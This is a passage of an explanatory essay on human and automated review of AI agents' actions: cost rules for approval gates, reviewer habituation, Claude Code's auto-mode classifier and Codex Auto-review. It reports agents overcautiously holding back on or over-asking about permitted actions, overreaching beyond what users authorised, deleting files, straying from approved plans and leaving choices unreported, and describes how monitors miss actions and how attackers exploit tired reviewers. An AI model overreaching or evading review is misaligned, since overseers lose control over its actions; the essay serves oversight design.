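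An agent that never asks may also succeed by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested four models on tasks with ambiguous requests, such as ones that could refer to more than one item on a website. In 69 of the 78 successful runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent chose an item while at least two were still plausible. Scoring only task completion would reward those guesses.

When the facts are clear but the user's permission is not, models err in both directions. The ten models Pochampally tested held back on 19% to 29% of the actions that most annotators would have taken, and went ahead with 20% to 59% of the actions that most annotators would not have taken. The models were especially strict about actions that the user had not requested. When the request no longer covered an action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the share of annotator votes for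 acting fell only from 81% to 53%.

These figures come from models judging a described action, and the same models asked for permission much less often when they did the work themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the corresponding tasks with a question. *SteerBench-Work* also relies on described actions, so its models might hold back less in real use. When a written rule settled the matter, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A team that can write down what an agent may do therefore has little reason to leave the question to the model's judgement.

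### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of missing facts it had found. Both precision and recall improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks improved the model's questions on software tasks.

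Counting only the points for each question, the model gains by asking when the chance that the question is relevant is above 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25%. If four facts are missing, each one found adds 0.25 at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A threshold this low may suit tasks that are impossible without the missing facts, but it would produce many needless questions in work where a wrong guess does little harm.

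Other methods estimate how useful an answer would be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. It asks only if the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking, and it can ask only a limited number of questions. Limits can be useful even when questions don't burden the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* found that the option to ask improved success on airline and retail tasks, but that too many questions distracted the agent with irrelevant material.

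A model can ask for clarification often and still judge poorly when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents on the value of clarification, reports that its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right choice on 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. Other methods asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how often they chose correctly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against blanket caution by pairing each task that an agent should complete with a nearly identical one where it should stop. One of its scores gives credit only if the agent gets both right.

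### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that an agent should work within an agreed scope that sets out what it may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. The model confirms the dates, hotel area and $4,000 budget in a single message, and can then make all the bookings. OpenAI warns that a scope so narrow it needs repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It also prefers reversible actions, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them.

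In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly tells the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as one of the faults of an overcautious model. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Neither document gives a general figure for how much worse a mistake must be than an interruption to justify checking in, so the model has to judge that.

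A product's instructions can change how readily a model escalates. *Proceed Without Asking*, by the Claude Code user elliotmilco, quotes a passage that the agent produced when asked about its behaviour, apparently from its system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model). The passage tells the agent to carry out reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. It also says that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, which elliotmilco said was false.

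The same instruction can affect models very differently. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gave shopping agents five levels of instruction, from cautious to permissive. With cautious instructions, every model held back from purchases that had weak evidence behind them. With the most permissive instructions, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still held back almost every time, while the smaller "mini" models almost never did.

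If the passage elliotmilco quotes is accurate, its claim that nobody can answer questions discourages all questions, including those about facts only the user knows.

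## How excess review weakens the reviews that matter

The cost rule covers one gate at a time and treats the reviewer's catch rate, s, as independent of how many other requests that person answers. In practice, one developer usually answers all of an agent's requests and reads the hundredth less carefully than the first. A needless request therefore takes a minute to answer and also makes the reviewer more likely to miss a fault later.

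### Adding the shared cost to the rule

Suppose one extra request lowers the reviewer's catch rate on each later request by a small amount, Δ. If a later action is wrong with probability p′ and would then lose L′, its expected loss rises by Δ·p′·L′. The sum of these increases over all the later requests is a shared cost, e, which has to be added to c:

p·s·L > c + e + (1 − p)·f·G

In the earlier example of three actions, the email gate was barely worth having, since each review cost $1 and prevented $1.50 of expected loss. Suppose that each review request lowers the catch rate on later ones by 0.2 percentage points, and that the team runs its production migration at the end of the day. The migration has a 1% chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $500. Each email review adds 0.2% of that, or $1, to the expected loss from the migration. The email review now costs $2 in total and still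 prevents only $1.50, so the team should drop it. The same is true whenever Δ, the drop in catch rate per request, is above 0.1 percentage points.

Reviewing all 100 file edits would do more damage because there are more of them. It would lower the catch rate from 50% to 30%, so the migration review would prevent $150 of expected loss instead of $250.

The harm a needless request does to other reviews depends on what the same person has to review afterwards, not on how important the request is. If the team runs the migration first thing in the morning, or gives it to a colleague who doesn't review the emails, e is close to zero and the email gate is worthwhile again.

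Excess review can make people less careful. They stop noticing a prompt they have seen many times. They search less thoroughly when faults are rare, and they learn to expect the answer to be yes. Requests also interrupt their other work.

### Habituation to a repeated prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it over a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Fifteen people viewed 40 security warnings from browsers, antivirus software and other programs while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved.

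Participants looked at an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition. Some other images appeared only once, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

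People might still obey a warning they barely look at, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones. The students used an online app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions and risked losing course credit if they accepted too many of these apps.

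At first, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so a prompt can lose its effect without being frequent. More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so rarity can't explain the fall. The students may also have learned that accepting did no harm, but both groups had that experience, so the 21-point gap probably comes from the changing design.

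Habituation to one gate matters more if it spreads to others. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a notice about their score. A single security warning appeared either after the first picture and before any notices, or after 14 notices.

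A warning that a website wanted the user's location looked much like the score notice. About 25% of participants accepted it when it came before the notices and about 46% when it came after them. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the figures were about 25% and 39%, a difference that only just reached significance. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after 14 notices than at the start. This suggests tiredness was not the cause, although people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

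A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications also carried over to security warnings. Changing how a warning looked, or what the user had to do to respond to it, reduced the effect.

These results support including e in the rule, because a reviewer can be habituated to an important prompt before ever seeing it. This is more likely when a coding agent uses the same box and "allow" button for test runs and deployments. Requiring the developer to type the name of the live site before deploying would probably reduce Δ, but the effect would wear off if the agent also used this design for routine requests.

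The term "approval fatigue" can be misleading because reviewers may click through a familiar prompt out of habit even when well rested.

### Rare faults and the expectation of yes

Harmful actions are much rarer at most gates than forbidden permissions were in the app experiment. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the target was present in either 50% or 1% of the images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare.

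One reason is that people stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had not looked at. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when the targets are rare, and drivers are less likely to notice rare hazards.

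A reviewer can also read the whole request and still lean towards approving it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching for rare targets found fewer of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they needed more evidence before reporting one. In their meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine the effect as this kind of shift in how much evidence people require. The habit can be partly physical. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get used to giving the "absent" response and give it before they have looked properly.

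Some of this shift is reasonable. Suppose 1% of commands are harmful, and one command has an odd feature that is ten times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones. That command still has only a 9.2% chance of being harmful, so a reviewer who thinks "this is probably fine" is right. But if the harm would be a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is about $4,600, so the reviewer should still refuse the command or ask about it. Reviewers learn from experience how often something goes wrong, but they learn little about how bad a rare failure would be.

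Removing needless requests therefore leaves the reviewer with less to read. It also increases the share of harmful requests among those that remain, which should raise the catch rate. That gain may be small in practice, because the experiment compared harmful shares of 50% and 1%, while a better trigger might only raise the share from 1% to 3%.

Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve searches for rare targets, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped, which was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which at a review gate means blocking more correct actions.

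### Interrupted work

A request also interrupts the reviewer's other work. A developer who is tracing a bug may need a minute to judge a command and several more to find their place again. Those extra minutes belong in c, but a team that times only the reading will leave them out. The developer may also answer quickly to get back to the bug, which could lower the catch rate.

There is little direct evidence of how much excess review harms work with coding agents. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway. Auto mode also lets the agent work longer without stopping, so the figure combines the effects of fewer interruptions and more work by the agent. It does not measure code quality.

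### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The same announcement, from August 2026, describes a direct test of how well people review an agent's commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

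The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

If the fall was steady, each prompt lowered the catch rate by roughly 0.2 percentage points, the figure assumed for the emails above. Under the cost rule, a gate that costs $1 per review pays for itself when p·L is above about $6 if the catch rate is 17%, but p·L has to be above $20 if the catch rate is 5%.

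The results also show that a person would have added little to the classifier. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. In the terms used earlier for imperfect checks, s′ was 5% even though s was 13.6%.

Accumulated prompts explain only part of the failure, however. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts would not have made them good reviewers. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from other software, or they may not have recognised the danger.

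The testers also had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and losing a folder in a test environment would not have affected them. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish a few careful people from many who were occasionally lucky. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quicker, less careful people to begin with.

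The comparison with the classifier needs even more caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gives no false alarm rate for the classifier or the human reviewers in this study, even though a reviewer could have caught 100% of the harmful commands by refusing everything. The commands were also designed to be obviously harmful. A person may add more when a command is harmful only because of something the classifier can't know, such as a promise to a customer.

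Even allowing for these objections, 13.6% is a poor catch rate. With 1,053 testers, chance could shift it by only about two percentage points in either direction. The finding that people miss most of the dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones is therefore fairly secure for this setting, though the exact decline with each prompt is much less certain.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

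Anthropic compares the 97% approval rate mentioned earlier with the 39% of plans that users reject, and takes the difference as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. But careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses all ten and, out of caution, 20 harmless ones, which gives an approval rate of 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 actions at random has the same rate but will probably approve all ten wrong ones.

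To tell whether reviewers are inattentive, a team has to know which requests they should have refused, and it knows this for requests it planted. Although its setting was artificial, the tester study is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Users' settings are another kind of evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had nearly equivalent rules for programs such as Python. A rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that deletes the user's files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive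 sessions began with the checks off.

Not all of these choices come from annoyance. Some users may work in a sandbox where a bad command can do little damage, and a rule that lets the agent run tests is sensible. But a broad rule removes useful prompts along with useless ones. Habituated reviewers catch fewer bad actions, but they can't catch any that a standing permission covers, because those actions run without review.

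In the software team example, the migration review is worth $249 a day after its own cost. If prompts about file edits raise by one percentage point the chance that the developer turns off all checks that day, they add $2.49 in expected losses to the shared cost. That is almost 50 times the expected loss that a single edit review prevents.

### Allocating work to a reviewer who tires

Researchers who study "learning to defer" train AI systems to decide which cases to hand to a person. Most of this work assumes that the person is equally reliable all day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) keeps that assumption but limits how many cases each person can take. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be wrong about each case, then assigns cases to minimize expected cost within those limits. In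 tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%.

A limit of this kind protects reviewers from an impossible workload, but it doesn't account for the analyst tiring before reaching it. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model accuracy as changing with workload. In their simulations, an expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. For one set of images, accuracy began at 70% to 90% and could eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has already handled and learns when handing over another is worth the effect on the expert's accuracy in later cases. It was more accurate than methods that assumed constant expert accuracy, on all four image collections and at every level of human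 involvement. But the simulated experts followed the kind of curve FALCON had been trained on.

Turan applied these ideas to approval gates, using the 125 agent actions mentioned earlier. Turan had labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. To test how much such labels depend on who assigns them, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance.

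Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the agreement among several raters with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means the raters agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the pragmatic reviewer would consider at least 42 requests needless that the cautious one would want to see. Real people might differ more or less than three versions of one model.

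Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The simulation sent the actions with the highest risk scores to this reviewer and let the others run. The table shows how much of the danger got through, counting both the dangerous actions that ran without review and those the reviewer missed.

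| Reviews before decline (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases, because reviewing low-risk actions left the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer did not tire, the catch rate would stay at 100% and escalating everything would let no dangerous actions through. The simulation does not show that real reviewers tire this way.

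A reviewer who starts at 100% is also far better than Anthropic's testers were, but this does not change the best share to escalate. If the whole curve were a sixth as high, the reviewer would catch a sixth as many dangerous actions at every level of escalation. Many more would get through, but the same level would still be best, because the best level depends on how the curve declines and not on where it starts.

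The 64% to 72% range is a poor target because two-thirds of the actions Turan studied were dangerous by his labels, compared with perhaps one in 500 for an ordinary agent. The best share to escalate could be far lower for such an agent. The simulation also counts only the danger let through. Counting the reviewer's time as well would lower the best share further, while giving more weight to the most harmful actions could raise or lower it. Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's declining attention by burying a harmful request among many harmless ones.

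A system could track the reviewer's performance instead of assuming how it changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes one that uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to hand over the next case. For some tests, the researchers based the pattern of decline on real people who had labelled photographs. They identified nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed the attention checks. Because the researchers chose these nine for their decline, the data show that such falls happen but not how common they are.

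When reviewers' performance declines, they may reject too much rather than approve too much. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A similar change at a gate would raise f, the share of right actions that the reviewer blocks, making later reviews less worthwhile even if the reviewer caught just as many faults.

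Tracking a reviewer's record is harder at an approval gate than in a labelling task, because a wrong approval may go unnoticed for weeks. With planted requests, a team knows immediately whether the reviewer decided correctly. It can estimate Δ for its own reviewers by placing some of these requests early in a session and some late. It would need about 100 of each to reliably detect a fall as large as the one from 17% to 5%, so most teams would have to combine results from several reviewers over some months.

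## Oversight that does not ask about each action

A team that removes a gate can still protect the action in other ways, each of which changes a different part of the cost rule. Some work before the agent starts, some while it runs and some after it finishes. None covers every kind of fault, so a sensible design usually combines several.

### Limits and rules set in advance

A sandbox mainly reduces L, the loss if a wrong action runs. In the earlier example, a bad production migration cost $50,000, and a review prevented $250 of expected loss. If the agent can reach only a copy of the database, a bad migration might cost $60 in staff time to rebuild the copy. With the same error rate and catch rate, a review then prevents $0.30 of expected loss.

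OpenAI has responded to a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. It said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nobody has said how many people work that way, so the reports don't show how much a sandbox lowers the risk.

The usual objection to fixed limits is that they get in the way of legitimate work, because somebody has to know in advance what a task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that remove the permissions a task doesn't seem to need. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. Those tasks would fail if the system strictly enforced the limits.

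A limit does less harm if an agent that reaches it can ask for an exception. Codex works this way, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the boundary, for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent often needs.

Deny rules bring p to zero for the actions they cover, and allow rules remove c, the burden of the review. Both work only when a program can recognise the action from its command, file or web address. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the written rules, and human checks put the share well below that. For example, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains, which no permission pattern does.

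Allow rules can also be too broad. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tying each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and excluding high-risk operations or asking again at set intervals.

### Approving a plan

Plan approval replaces many short reviews with one longer one, which usually reduces the total work of reviewing. It can also help reviewers catch more faults that no single step reveals, such as a tidy series of edits that solves the wrong problem. But a plan leaves out details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later command.

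The agent may also depart from the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Some models followed it closely, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the departures and improved the results. The plan was a general instruction, so agents may behave differently with a plan that the user has just approved.

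Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested approved plans directly in *WAYPOINT*, whose planning tool is unrelated to the Columbia tool of the same name. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, which lists the agent's assumptions and the criteria for the finished work. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised, meeting 11 of the 18 requirements that developers had added to the ordinary plans and 31 of the 33 added to the Waypoint plans. Six of the seven failures with ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages.

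The developers asked for different things in the two conditions, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the tool's effect. Review and revision also took longer with Waypoint, averaging 18 minutes compared with 8.2. People skim plans as well as prompts, and five of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed beforehand had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

Every finished program passed the researchers' tests, including one that lacked the web and mobile changes in its plan. A team that relies on plan approval therefore needs to compare the finished work with the plan as well as run the tests.

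### An automated reviewer in Claude Code

An automated reviewer lowers c, the cost of each review, to the price of a model call, and its catch rate need not fall as the number of requests grows. It has to judge both what an action would do and whether the user has authorised it.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without any review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect the edits later through version control. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let risky actions bypass the classifier.

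The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured how the second stage changed the errors:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
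| Overreaching actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, as in the earlier example of a noisy trigger. Over 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about 19 of the 20 harmful actions and 848 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Precision rises from about 2% to 29%, but two more harmful actions get through.

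The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

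When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which tries to find a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually means one more attempt by the agent instead of a minute of the developer's time. This makes G small in the cost rule. Retrying doesn't help when the blocked action is the only way to finish the job, such as a deployment the user wants.

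Claude Code asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running without an interactive session, the program ends instead. The second stage keeps these limits from stopping ordinary work by cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. In a session with 235 checked actions, this lowers the average number of wrong refusals from 20, enough to reach the session limit, to about one.

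Refusals alone don't show that the classifier is useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic treats as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4%, roughly 10% of sessions with about 25 checked actions each would include a refusal even if every action were harmless.

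### Harm in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

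However, users chose which mode to work in. Auto mode started as an optional preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and manual approval was still the default in May and June. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who usually works in auto mode but checks each tool call by hand on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

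Two other differences between the groups could affect the comparison. Auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, since Claude works for longer between interruptions. Each session therefore has more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Some "manual" users had allow rules so broad that they never saw many of the commands, so their sessions are a poor test of human review.

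The way sessions were flagged is a more serious problem. Suppose serious harm occurred in 63 of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe, although harm was equally common in both modes. If the systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less readily than manual ones, the real difference would be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

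The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents. The study with 1,053 testers is better evidence that the classifier detects obvious danger more often than an inattentive person does. Randomly assigning modes would provide better evidence still. Anthropic could also compare harm across all sessions of users who had never set a default, before and after auto mode became the default on 14 August.

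### OpenAI's design for Codex

In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve Codex's requests to go outside its sandbox. OpenAI says this changes only who reviews a request and gives Codex no additional permissions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Most of the actions needed no reviewer, so the choice of sandbox boundary matters as much as the quality of the reviewer.

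OpenAI's Codex also interrupts the agent's turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again.

In tests, OpenAI's Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 83% of real ones. These rates are hard to compare because the two sets may differ greatly in difficulty. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% were not necessarily all false alarms, because if users approved requests without checking them, some may have deserved refusal.

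A direct comparison doesn't show which reviewer is better either. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions hidden in the material the agent read. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With the safeguards off, the rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap comes from the models. Codex's safeguards blocked more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without them, but too few attacks succeeded against Claude without safeguards to measure how well auto mode blocks them.

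### A reviewer that makes the same mistakes

If the reviewer is also a language model, it may overlook the same faults as the agent, which lowers s, the catch rate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. It found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. By the formula given earlier for two correlated steps, the measured correlations would raise that to 4.2% within a family and 3.3% between families.

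Choosing a reviewer from another developer therefore helps less than one might expect. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a different way of reading the models' judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate reviewer would usually help more. The experiment used simple true-or-false claims, so the correlations for agent actions could be quite different.

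*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports similar evidence from a test of code and documents with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another developer's model together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, which may simply have been the stronger reviewer.

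Separating the reviewer from the agent's conversation is a more promising remedy. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged their own actions more leniently when those actions appeared earlier in the same conversation. In one test, models distinguished correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when they rated their own code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in a single reply.

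Claude Code and Codex both use a separate model call for review. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier so that neither can influence the verdict. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Codex shows its reviewer the tool results, which provides more context but also exposes the reviewer to whatever the agent has read.

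Deny rules and sandboxes don't depend on a model's judgement. According to Anthropic's settings guide, Claude Code applies deny rules, and rules that require it to ask the user, before an action reaches the classifier.

### Checking finished work and watching live

A review of finished work covers many actions at once and can raise d, the chance that someone notices a fault while it can still be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing a completed unit of work as a single set of changes, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

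Reviewing an agent's changes afterward is too late to prevent an irreversible action, and the changes alone may not show why the agent made them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent did not report, such as an assumption it made to fill a gap or a departure from its instructions. A report of these choices would also help a reviewer compare the work with an approved plan.

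If even that takes too long, a team can review a random sample. Reading 5% of an agent's invoices cuts review time by 95%, but the sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular mistake. Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults. If the agent makes the same mistake on 100 invoices, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Samples can also be used to estimate p, but not how much an automated reviewer misses. If one action in 500 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of those, only about one approved action in 2,900 is harmful. A sample of 300 approved actions would usually contain no harmful ones, so planted actions are the better test here too.

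Watching an agent removes the need to approve each action but takes continuous attention. It works only if the watcher notices a fault in time to stop it, and people often aren't watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. Even people who are watching can miss things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live screen, and often missing actions because the display changed too fast. A watcher can interrupt a long run of misguided edits, but not a deletion that takes a second.

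### Sorting actions into tiers

The three tiers that AWS recommends (run freely, notify, wait for approval) are a simple way to combine these methods. AWS also advises automatically filtering out actions that violate company policy, so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action.

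AWS is more cautious than Anthropic and OpenAI about letting a model make the decision. Its security guidance says ordinary code should determine the risk level, because untrusted material could influence a model that has read it. A model's assessment can be an additional input. This approach makes sense for a bank transfer, where the amount and the recipient largely determine the risk. It is harder to apply to shell commands, which can do almost anything, and a purely rule-based system would probably send many harmless ones to a person for approval.

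The two AWS pages also differ on small changes. The tiered guidance lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, while the security guidance requires one reviewer to approve low-risk writes. For the file edit that loses $2 when it goes wrong, the required review would cost $1 and prevent five cents of expected loss.

### One deployment arranged in two ways

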